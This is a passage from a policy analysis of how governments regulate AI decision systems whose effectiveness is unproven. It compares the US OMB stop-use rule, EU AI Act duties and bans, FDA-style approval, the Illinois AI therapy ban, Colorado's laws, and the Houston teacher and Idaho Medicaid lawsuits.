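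Their distinction creates a difficulty for anyone who wants AI to be unlawful until justified. Such a rule limits what organisations may do, so by this reasoning a lack of evidence could be grounds for postponing it. This difficulty can be answered for bail and welfare, because a state that jails people or cuts off their income owes them a justification whether or not anyone has shown that AI systems usually do harm. The *Puttaswamy* argument likewise begins with the person's rights and needs no statistics about AI. No such prior duty exists for a film recommender, so a government that wants to restrict one should have to show why.

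Hiring falls somewhere in between, because a private employer has more freedom to choose than a court does, but people need work. A legislature that is unsure could start with a process rule and decide in advance what would follow from the results. For example, it could require employers to interview a small random sample of the applicants their tool would reject, and to stop using the tool for rejections if those applicants prove as good as the ones it favours. People who disagree about whether hiring tools work could still agree on that rule.

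## Rules that stop or restrict use when evidence is missing

A duty to justify a system has little effect unless the law also specifies what happens when nobody can. Governments have used three kinds of rule. A stop-use rule requires an organisation to stop using a system that lacks certain safeguards. An entry condition keeps a system off the market until its provider has met certain requirements. A ban prohibits a use, so nobody has to assess the evidence for a particular system. Any of these rules can block useful systems, allow unsound ones, or let organisations avoid the rule by relabelling a system.

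| Rule | What triggers it | Evidence required | Who judges it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal stop-use rule | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Testing, an impact assessment and five other practices | The agency that uses the system | The agency must stop, unless it grants itself a waiver |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | The system's intended purpose is on a list | Risk management, suitable data and tests against thresholds set beforehand | Usually the provider | The provider may not sell the system |
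| US approval of medicines | A company wants to sell a new drug | Controlled trials that show the drug works | A government agency | The company may not sell the drug |
| EU ban on inferring emotions | A system infers emotions from biometric data at work or in education | None, because evidence can't lift the ban | The legislature, in advance | Not applicable |
| Illinois ban on AI therapy | Someone offers therapy that no licensed professional conducts | None, because evidence can't lift the ban | The legislature, in advance | Not applicable |

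### The US stop-use rule

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. It covers federal agencies' own use of AI outside national security systems. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, safety, job, credit or access to public services. The definition applies whether or not a human oversees the decision. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including bail decisions, medical diagnosis, fraud detection in public benefits and the screening of job applicants.

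For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight, offer people a review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

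Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. If a use does not meet them, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". It must also stop if it can't properly reduce the risks. NIST's playbook, by contrast, leaves open whether a system may go ahead when nobody can measure a risk.

There are two exceptions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in and out where possible, and the agency follows the practices where practicable. The same officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and publish a summary.

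This rule is easy to apply because an inspector can tell from a file whether a test took place. But OMB sets no minimum score, so an agency can complete all seven practices without showing that its system works.

### What agencies did at the deadline

After the deadline, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the new compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and monitoring as in development. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation,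 Commerce, and Health and Human Services had published no update and did not reply.

The duties stopped applying to some systems when agencies reclassified them. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But outsiders can't tell from the label alone whether a change is correct, and a new label removes all seven duties at once.

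FedScoop found almost no waivers. One of the few covered a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy had labelled not high-impact anyway. Agencies have some reason to prefer relabelling a use as not high-impact, since they must recertify a waiver every year but face no such deadline for the label.

Suppose an agency says that a fraud score is not a principal basis for caseworkers' decisions because they barely look at it. The agency could test this by hiding the score in a random sample of cases, as researchers did in the Dane County bail trial. If caseworkers refuse 12 percent of high-scoring claims when they see the score and 4 percent when they don't, the score accounts for two-thirds of the refusals made when they see it, and the agency's description is wrong.

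Enforcement is the rule's other weak point. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces or other biometric data against a database. Someone they misidentify can't use the memorandum to make the department stop using the app, because OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. The agency that wants to use a system also tests it, labels it and decides whether to switch it off, and OMB is the main outside check.

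### Testing when most outcomes are missing

Under the memorandum, agencies must plan tests that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". If they have no access to the code or data, they may run cases through the system and observe its outputs, or give test data to the vendor and accept the vendor's results. Such tests can satisfy the rule while missing the failures that selective labels cause.

For example, a benefits agency might handle 100,000 claims and have investigated 2,000 of them. It wants to suspend payment on any claim that a new model flags until the claimant sends more documents. When the agency tests the model on the 2,000 investigated claims, it flags 500, and 300 of those claims were wrong, so its precision appears to be 60 percent. But the model flags 10,000 of the full 100,000 claims, and nobody has investigated 9,500 of those. Its true precision could be anywhere from 3 percent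 (300 of 10,000) to 98 percent (9,800 of 10,000).

Monitoring may not correct the figure later. Some claimants will never send the documents because they are ill or didn't understand the letter, and their cases will look like fraud in the records. The impact assessment must describe whether the data suit the purpose, so a careful reviewer could notice the problem. But the agency employs the reviewer, and OMB does not require anyone to report how many outcomes are missing.

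In this case the evidence is easy to get. If the agency investigated 400 randomly chosen flagged claims before suspending any payments, it would know the model's precision to within about five percentage points. OMB could prompt such checks by requiring agencies to state the share of flagged people whose outcomes are unknown (95 percent in this case). For bail, the agency could usually report only a range, and it would have to show that detention is justified throughout that range.

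### What the EU requires before sale

The EU's AI Act applies to private companies and public bodies, and its main duties fall on the provider, the organisation that makes a system. A system is normally high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including education, employment, credit and public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Providers may sell such systems once they meet the duties in Articles 9 to 15.

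Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Before sale, it must test the system against measures and probability thresholds it set in advance. Articles 11 to 14 require technical documentation, automatic logs, information for the organisations using the system, and human oversight. Under Article 15, the system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider declares in the instructions for use.

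Article 10 comes closest to addressing missing evidence. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom customers will use the system. The provider must state its assumptions about what the data measure, identify any gaps that prevent compliance, and determine how to address them. A company that sells a credit model would have to consider that it has no repayment records for people whom lenders refused. OMB's memorandum has no equally specific requirement.

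The Act is less clear about what happens when nobody can obtain the missing data. On a strict reading, a provider that can't show its data are representative may not sell the model. On a lenient reading, the provider can state an assumption about the refused applicants, judge the remaining risk acceptable and sell it. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which may exclude the risk from missing outcomes. A provider could truthfully declare 90 percent accuracy on accepted applicants, so a bank reading the instructions should ask which applicants the figure covers.

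### The provider as its own examiner

The provider usually chooses between these readings. Under Article 43, providers of systems in every Annex III area except biometrics assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. They follow the procedure in Annex VI, checking their quality management, examining their technical documentation, and verifying that their design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. National authorities can investigate later, and the European Commission can extend outside inspection to these areas.

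The hiring tool that gives random scores would pass its tests if the provider chose equal selection rates as the main measure, and would fail if the provider chose the ability to predict job performance. An authority could reject the first choice, but perhaps only after the tool had screened thousands of applicants.

Article 6 also allows a provider to decide that its system for a listed use is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk and does only certain limited tasks, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. Systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, are never exempt. A model like Rotterdam's, which scored individual welfare recipients, therefore could not be exempt.

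The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make relabelling harder. A provider could not avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human to the process, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The provider also could not split a CV-ranking tool into a part that extracts facts and a part that compares them, then call each part preparatory, because authorities would assess the parts together. This is a firmer test than "principal basis", which depends on how much weight officials give to an output.

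Providers that exempt themselves must still register the system in a public EU database. The Commission's 2025 plan to simplify the Act would have dropped this duty, but lawmakers kept it, according to the law firm Cooley. They did shorten the entry, removing, among other things, the provider's summary of why the system is not high-risk. Authorities can still request the full reasoning, but a journalist or job applicant can't read it in the database.

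### Why the EU postponed the duties

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and toys, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

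Standards matter here because the Act leaves much open. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duty, so the standard will largely determine what "appropriate" accuracy means. In guidance written before the postponement, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, listed the standard for accuracy and robustness as still in development. Standards are also written largely out of public view. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness from the organisations that write them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If these organisations decide what counts as enough evidence about a welfare or hiring system, the people subject to it have a strong interest in seeing how they decide.

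Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and the changes largely cosmetic, so the postponement has only given Brussels more time. She is right that the delay solves nothing, at least for missing outcomes, because no standard can supply repayment records for loans that nobody made. But a standard could require providers to report a range when records are missing, and to state how wrong their assumptions could be before the system fails its threshold.

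The delay also lets more systems stay outside the high-risk duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new copies. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could still be on sale unchanged in 2035 without meeting any of the duties. If its vendor discovered that the tool misjudged older applicants and significantly redesigned it, all the duties would apply. Most vendors will update their products anyway to keep up with competitors, but the exemption gives a vendor with a flawed tool a reason to leave it alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

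### Approval on the model of medicines

Some scholars want an outside agency to judge the evidence for an AI system before it is sold, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for drugs. Since 1962, US law has required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a new drug works. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective.

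This model is attractive for unvalidated systems because it requires trials of the whole policy of using a system. The makers of a sepsis alert would have to show that patients do better when hospitals use it, and a high AUROC on old records would not be enough.

Drug regulation also offers a rare estimate of how many unproven products turn out not to work. After 1962, the FDA reviewed drugs that companies were already selling without proof that they worked. It found more than 1,000 of roughly 3,400 products ineffective, or about three in ten. Nobody has made a comparable review of the AI systems that courts, employers and welfare offices already use. The share of those that don't work could be higher or lower, but the drug review suggests that popularity with professionals is weak evidence that a product works.

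Critics say strict approval rules keep useful drugs from the public. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without clearly improving their quality. The decline had begun before 1962, so the law may not account for all of it. Any harm from lost drugs is hard to count, because no record identifies the patients who would have benefited from a drug that was never developed.

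Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell raise a different objection in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that approval fits the most advanced general-purpose models poorly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many organisations share in building and using a system. Narrower tools raise similar problems. A tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, whereas Epic's sepsis model needed very different alert levels in Michigan and Georgia. A vendor may also replace a model before a trial of it has finished.

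Approval therefore suits a tool with one purpose, a measurable outcome and a fairly stable design. A dropout warning system might qualify. For a bail score, an agency could accept a trial like Dane County's, but it would have to decide how far the result applies elsewhere. Approval is least suited to a general-purpose chatbot, which people use in thousands of ways its maker never tested.

### Mental health chatbots and the FDA

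Even when an outside agency judges the evidence, whether a product needs authorisation can depend on how its maker describes it, as the FDA's experience with mental health chatbots shows. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. Low-risk products that promise only general wellness, such as stress management, mostly fall outside its control. A company therefore needs authorisation if it says its chatbot treats depression, but may not if it offers a chatbot that has much the same conversations as a friendly companion for difficult days.

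In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The FDA had not yet authorised any such device. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor could prescribe to an adult with depression, then harder cases, such as a version sold without a prescription and one for children. An advisory committee can only make recommendations, and the meeting did not create an approval route for these products or bring general-purpose chatbots under the FDA's control.

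This arrangement can favour companies that make modest claims over those that seek approval. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that relied mainly on scripted replies, closed in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements were a major reason. People could still discuss their depression with general-purpose chatbots whose makers had never applied for authorisation. In this market, a strict entry condition probably blocked a relatively cautious product and left less tested ones available.

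The FDA could narrow this gap by also considering how people use a product. If a company's records showed that a large share of users regularly turned to the product for help with depression, the FDA could require the company to study what happens to them, whatever it claims in its advertisements. This would be harder to administer than a rule based on claims, because the company holds the records and has a reason not to examine them.

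### The EU ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

Unusually for a legal text, the Act's explanatory preamble cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems (Recital 44), because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. It lists the systems' main faults as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and results that don't carry over well to other settings. In comments to the Dutch data protection authority, the privacy group EPIC disputes the technology's assumptions that emotions correspond closely to particular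 facial expressions and that they do so in every culture.

These doubts largely concern construct validity. Suppose a developer pays people to label the emotions in photographs of faces, and its model agrees with their labels 95 percent of the time. If a call-centre worker smiles because the job requires it, the model will label the worker happy. More labelled photographs would help the model predict the labellers' answers, but they would not show what the worker feels. The developer could ask workers how they feel, though they may not answer honestly if their employer will see the result.

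Recital 44 bases the ban on both weak science and the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people can't easily refuse. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* also links the ban to this imbalance, and cites discrimination risks and workers' health and safety. The objection about power would apply even to an accurate system, which might be more intrusive than an inaccurate one.

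This second reason helps explain why the ban covers only workplaces and schools. A shop may still use emotion recognition on its customers, subject to the high-risk duties. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, calls this a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle, since the scientific doubts apply everywhere. His objection is strong where people have no real choice, as at a border crossing. However, emotion recognition belongs to the biometric category, so under Article 43 its providers need an outside assessment if no official standard exists or they haven't fully followed it. A permitted emotion detector may therefore face a stricter check than a hiring tool.

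The ban has several boundaries that a vendor could exploit. Under Recital 18, happiness, shame and amusement are emotions, but pain and fatigue are physical states. A camera that warns a lorry driver about drowsiness is therefore legal, for good reason, but a vendor could also sell a camera that detects "tiredness" in office staff when its real use is to find out who is bored. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban seems to leave out systems that infer intentions, so a vendor might claim to predict who plans to resign instead of who is unhappy. Software that judges mood from the wording of emails also falls outside the ban, because text is not biometric data.

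The exceptions could be another way around the ban if authorities read them broadly. An employer might say that it measures stress to protect its workers' health. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission interpreted the medical exception narrowly, to cover uses such as therapy but not general monitoring of stress at work. This keeps the exception from making the ban ineffective, but it would also block a system that could detect burnout early, if a working one were developed.

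### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 through its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public in the state, including through AI. Professionals may use AI for administrative tasks and, with the client's consent in some cases, for supporting work such as notes. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent treatment decisions or detect emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

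The ban is easier to apply than a test of effectiveness, because an inspector only has to show that a company offers therapy and that no licensed person conducts it. It also protects people who might trust a chatbot in a crisis because the company calls it a therapist. But it treats an untested chatbot the same as one that has done well in a trial.

At least one therapy chatbot has been tested in a randomized trial. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, or at high risk of one, to use a chatbot called Therabot or join a waiting list. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 percent, significantly more than on the waiting list. The trial can't show that Therabot is as good as a human therapist,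 or even better than some other form of regular attention, and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger. Still, this is better evidence than exists for most of the systems in courts and welfare offices. In Illinois, a company could not use this evidence to lift the ban on offering Therabot as therapy without a licensed professional.

Whether the ban does more good than harm depends partly on what people would do without a chatbot. Those who would see a therapist may be better off if no chatbot claims to replace one, but those who can't afford a therapist may get no help. Legislators had no data on how many people are in each group, and the ban won't produce any.

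Companies can also avoid the ban by changing what they promise. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so a company may be able to sell much the same chatbot as a wellness coach. In practice, the ban restricts how companies advertise their chatbots more than what the chatbots say to users. Utah instead allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. This keeps a possibly useful service available but doesn't establish whether it works.

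A legislature could write a ban that leaves room for better evidence by exempting registered trials with trained staff on call and setting a date on which the ban would lapse unless lawmakers renewed it after reviewing the results. OMB's conditions for pilots, which include limited scale, fixed duration and a right to opt out, would be a reasonable starting point for therapy chatbots. They would suit workplace emotion recognition less well, because employees may not feel free to refuse a trial their manager proposes.

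## Explanation, challenge and a say for the people affected

Bans and stop-use rules apply to a whole system. A legislature can instead let the system run and give each person a way to challenge how it affected them. The usual rights are notice that a system was involved, an explanation, correction of wrong data, review by a human, and an appeal. People can use these rights even if nobody has validated the system, but they will catch only certain kinds of error this way.

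The employer described earlier uses a model to predict who will leave within a year. Its workers often left because the last bus ran before their shift ended. The model gives a low score to an applicant who lives far away, and the employer rejects her.

| Right | What it could catch in her case |
|---|---|
| Notice | Nothing by itself, but she learns that there is a score to challenge |
| Explanation | The score depends on her distance from work, which doesn't matter because she drives |
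| Correction | The file has her old address |
| Human review | The model's forecast doesn't fit someone with a car |
| Appeal | The reviewer broke the employer's own rules by never opening her file |

Suppose the model rejects 30 percent of the reliable applicants from one district and 20 percent of those from another. Every rejection letter looks equally plausible, and no applicant can see the difference from her own file. An investigator would need about 290 reliable applicants from each district to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The investigator would also have to know which applicants were reliable, which the employer never learns about the people it rejects.

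Appeals are also a poor measure of how often a system is wrong. If m people receive an unfavourable decision, a of them appeal and w win, and every appeal ends in the right result, the share of wrong decisions lies between

w / m and (w + m − a) / m.

If an institution makes 1,000 decisions and 30 of 50 appeals succeed, the share of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 3 to 98 percent, even if every appeal was decided correctly, because the other 950 decisions were never reviewed. The institution could cite the 3 percent of decisions it overturned and its critics the 60 percent of appeals that succeeded, and both figures would be correct. The institution could narrow the range by putting a random sample of unchallenged decisions through the same review.

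### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The table compares the two laws, using ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* for the duties that lawmakers dropped and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) for the new ones.

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 |
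|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated technology that materially influences a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, credit or public benefits |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Checks on the whole system | Yearly impact assessments and a risk management programme | None, but companies must keep records for three years |
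| Reports to the attorney general | Any algorithmic discrimination found | None |
| Rights after an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | A description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |

The new law mostly keeps the individual rights that the 2024 act gave people, in a somewhat different form, but it removes the duties to examine the system as a whole.

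When Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act, he complained that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Industry pressed for changes, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. The attorney general then agreed to delay enforcement. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first one "was pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026.

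The new law had support beyond business. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a disability coalition and a technology trade group among its supporters at a Senate hearing. The state Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and several labour groups asked for amendments.

Under the new law, a vendor must tell its customers about a system's known limitations but doesn't have to look for unknown ones, so a vendor that has tested very little will have little to disclose. The right to correct data covers facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An applicant who disputes only the conclusion must therefore rely on human review.

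The law sets a good standard for that review. The reviewer must have the authority and training to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. But the employer has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". At 15 minutes per review, an employer that rejects 20,000 people a year would need 5,000 hours to review every rejection. If one in 20 of those people asked for a review, the employer would need only 250 hours and would find it much harder to argue that this was commercially unreasonable.

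Activities related to fraud prevention are exempt, so a Colorado agency with a model like Rotterdam's might not have to give its claimants any of these rights. People also can't sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Lawmakers gave his department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work would take 0.4 of an employee. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he acts.

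The attorney general's implementing rules are still in dispute. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October draft goes beyond the law, and asks for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has said only that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. EPIC and two other advocacy groups want stronger rules.

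Dropping the yearly assessments may be a smaller loss than it seems, because a company could have completed them without outcome data for the people it turned away. But they would at least have required someone to look at all the decisions together once a year. Under the new law, nobody has to look for a difference like the one between the two districts, although a company that discriminates can still face claims under other Colorado laws.

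### Teachers who could not check their scores

A right to challenge a score does little for someone who can't find out how it was calculated. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to rate many of its teachers. The software compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories.

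The district wanted to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and low scores became grounds for not renewing a contract. The local union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, a teacher who doubted a score could do almost nothing about it. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them, although he had seen far more of the code than any teacher could.

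The district also declined to correct individual mistakes. It said that changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge noted that if one teacher's wrong data can affect everyone's score, a teacher would need the data on all the others to verify her own score.

He let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. He dismissed their claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". In effect, the teachers had a right to check the arithmetic but not to demand proof that the result measured effectiveness. A district could have met the procedural requirement by publishing every equation and correcting every typing error, even if its scores measured effectiveness poorly.

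The two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. A right to an explanation can therefore stop a system that nobody has shown to be invalid, if the vendor would rather lose a customer than reveal how the system works.

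### Fourteen years of litigation in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community. An assessor records each person's needs, and a formula turns the answers into a yearly budget. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments. When the state cut people's budgets in 2011, the notices didn't explain why. The resulting lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, dates from 18 January 2012, according to the ACLU's Idaho branch.

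The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state built its budget formula. The state started with 3,512 records, discarded those with errors or gaps, including one that listed a participant's budget as $24 million, and ended up using 733. State officials estimated that the formula set too low a budget for 10 to 15 percent of participants. The judge wrote that "averages do not negate specifics" in response to their argument that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed.

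The state had never checked how many people got too little. A manager testified that the state had planned regular tests but stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit. Litigation can bring out existing evidence, as it did here, but it can also discourage an institution from producing more.

The appeals were no substitute for testing. Managers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. The state didn't let participants use the assessor's scoring booklet at a hearing, although a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and nobody was paid to help them appeal. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice.

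The judge held that the formula was so unreliable that using it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. He told the state to improve the formula and test it regularly, write standards for appeals, and make sure every participant had someone competent to help. This went further than the Houston ruling, which did not address whether the scores were valid. The Idaho participants could point to the state's own estimate of how often its formula failed and its record of never having checked.

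In the settlement that followed, the state agreed to develop a new system and, according to the ACLU of Idaho, to verify its accuracy regularly. The replacement, an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, had the same problem as Houston's software, because its publisher refused to let participants see the manual. In 2023 the court ruled that the state couldn't use the assessment while hiding the manual, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho.

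The state had already missed a June 2022 court deadline. In its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt and ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. The judge, who had presided for more than 13 years, wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements of this kind. The state still had no new tool by April 2026, when the Idaho Capital Sun published *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026).

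Participants have gained a good deal in the meantime. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each person's budget stays at its highest level since July 2011, and Medicaid pays trained helpers for appeals. But the state still has no tested way to decide how much care each person needs. In 2026 lawmakers also cut the rates the state pays some providers, and some lawmakers argued that earlier raises had been meant partly for a new tool that was never introduced. Participants may therefore keep the same budget but have fewer providers to choose from.

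### What human reviewers do with a score

Participants in Idaho could have a person reconsider the budget set by the formula until the state abolished this review, and 62 percent of the reconsidered budgets went up. This shows that reviewers were willing to disagree with the formula when they had the power to. It doesn't mean that 62 percent of all budgets were wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a low budget.

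In other settings reviewers have deferred much more. A 2012 review of medical decision software by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt found that wrong advice from the software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. If clinicians would get 20 cases in 100 wrong without the software, they would get about 25 wrong after bad advice. Poland used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into groups for different kinds of help. Clerks changed the system's choice in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to research for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. The clerks may sometimes have agreed with the score, but they also had little time to question it.

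Staff at Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline did better. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that a software fault had caused the county's risk-scoring tool to show call workers some wrong scores. The workers were more likely to go against the tool when its score was wrong, even where this needed a supervisor's approval. Their other information about the family gave them grounds to doubt the score. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has much weaker grounds for doubt. In Houston, where officials had defined an ineffective teacher by the score, the judge thought it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely disregard the score.

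An institution can test its reviewers by secretly adding files with altered scores to their work. If the reviewers uphold the altered scores as often as the real ones, the review isn't protecting the people affected.

Even a careful reviewer needs something to check the decision against. When a welfare office says that it overpaid someone, the reviewer can use bank statements to establish what that person was owed. But no document can show whether a bank is right that a loan applicant would probably default. The reviewer can correct the applicant's income, or notice that the model's training data included no one in her situation, but can otherwise only replace the model's forecast with their own. The bank still won't learn whether the people whose appeals fail would have repaid.

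A reviewer who can't know the right answer can still choose a compromise. For example, a bank could offer a smaller loan, or an employer could offer a paid trial shift. These options reduce the harm of a mistake and produce some of the missing evidence. Colorado's definition of human review allows a reviewer to "modify" a decision as well as approve or override it, which leaves room for such compromises.

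In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look acceptable. He proposes that agencies show evidence that their proposed oversight works, then submit the case for the algorithm to public review and approval before adopting it. Public review would give people a say in whether a system is used at all, which a right to challenge individual decisions does not.

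### Choices that testing cannot make

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue for involving the public on the grounds that some questions about a system's safety have no technical answer. They start from the vagueness of words like "safe" and distinguish three reasons why people may disagree about where such a word applies.

Sometimes there is a right answer that nobody has found yet. A city may not know how many wrongful home visits its welfare model causes, but could find out through research. Sometimes groups use the same word differently, as when an official counts a forgotten form as fraud and a recipient doesn't. And sometimes people understand each other and know the facts, but the options have no common measure. Recovering more money and frightening fewer families are both good, and no formula determines how much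 of one is worth how much of the other.

Developers settle such questions anyway when they decide what problem to solve, which facts to use and what the model should optimise. Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to take part in these decisions and have lasting channels for dissent. They see deliberation as a goal of AI safety as well as a way to reach it.

The argument is persuasive about values, but deliberation can't supply the missing data on outcomes. In the invented court, a public meeting could debate whether 25 percent is the right threshold for detention and who should bear the burden when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The debate couldn't narrow the range for the tool's precision, which runs from 5 to 88 percent.

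Ordinary people can sometimes narrow such a range, though, because they know things the records leave out. In 1993 the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz built on this idea when they proposed post-normal science, an approach to problems where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They would widen peer review to an "extended peer community" that includes the people affected. Its members would examine the quality of the evidence and contribute their own, instead of only stating their preferences.

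A wider group of reviewers will notice different problems, but it can still miss an important one. The employer's workers could have quickly explained why people on the late shift kept leaving. In Idaho, the service coordinator described what an appeal involves, including hours of gathering documents for clients who couldn't read the notice. The judge learned more about the safeguard from that description than any count of appeals could have shown. But the working group that evaluated three replacement tools for Idaho included disability advocates and the participants' lawyers, and apparently nobody foresaw that the publisher would keep the manual secret.

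### Who takes part, and with what power

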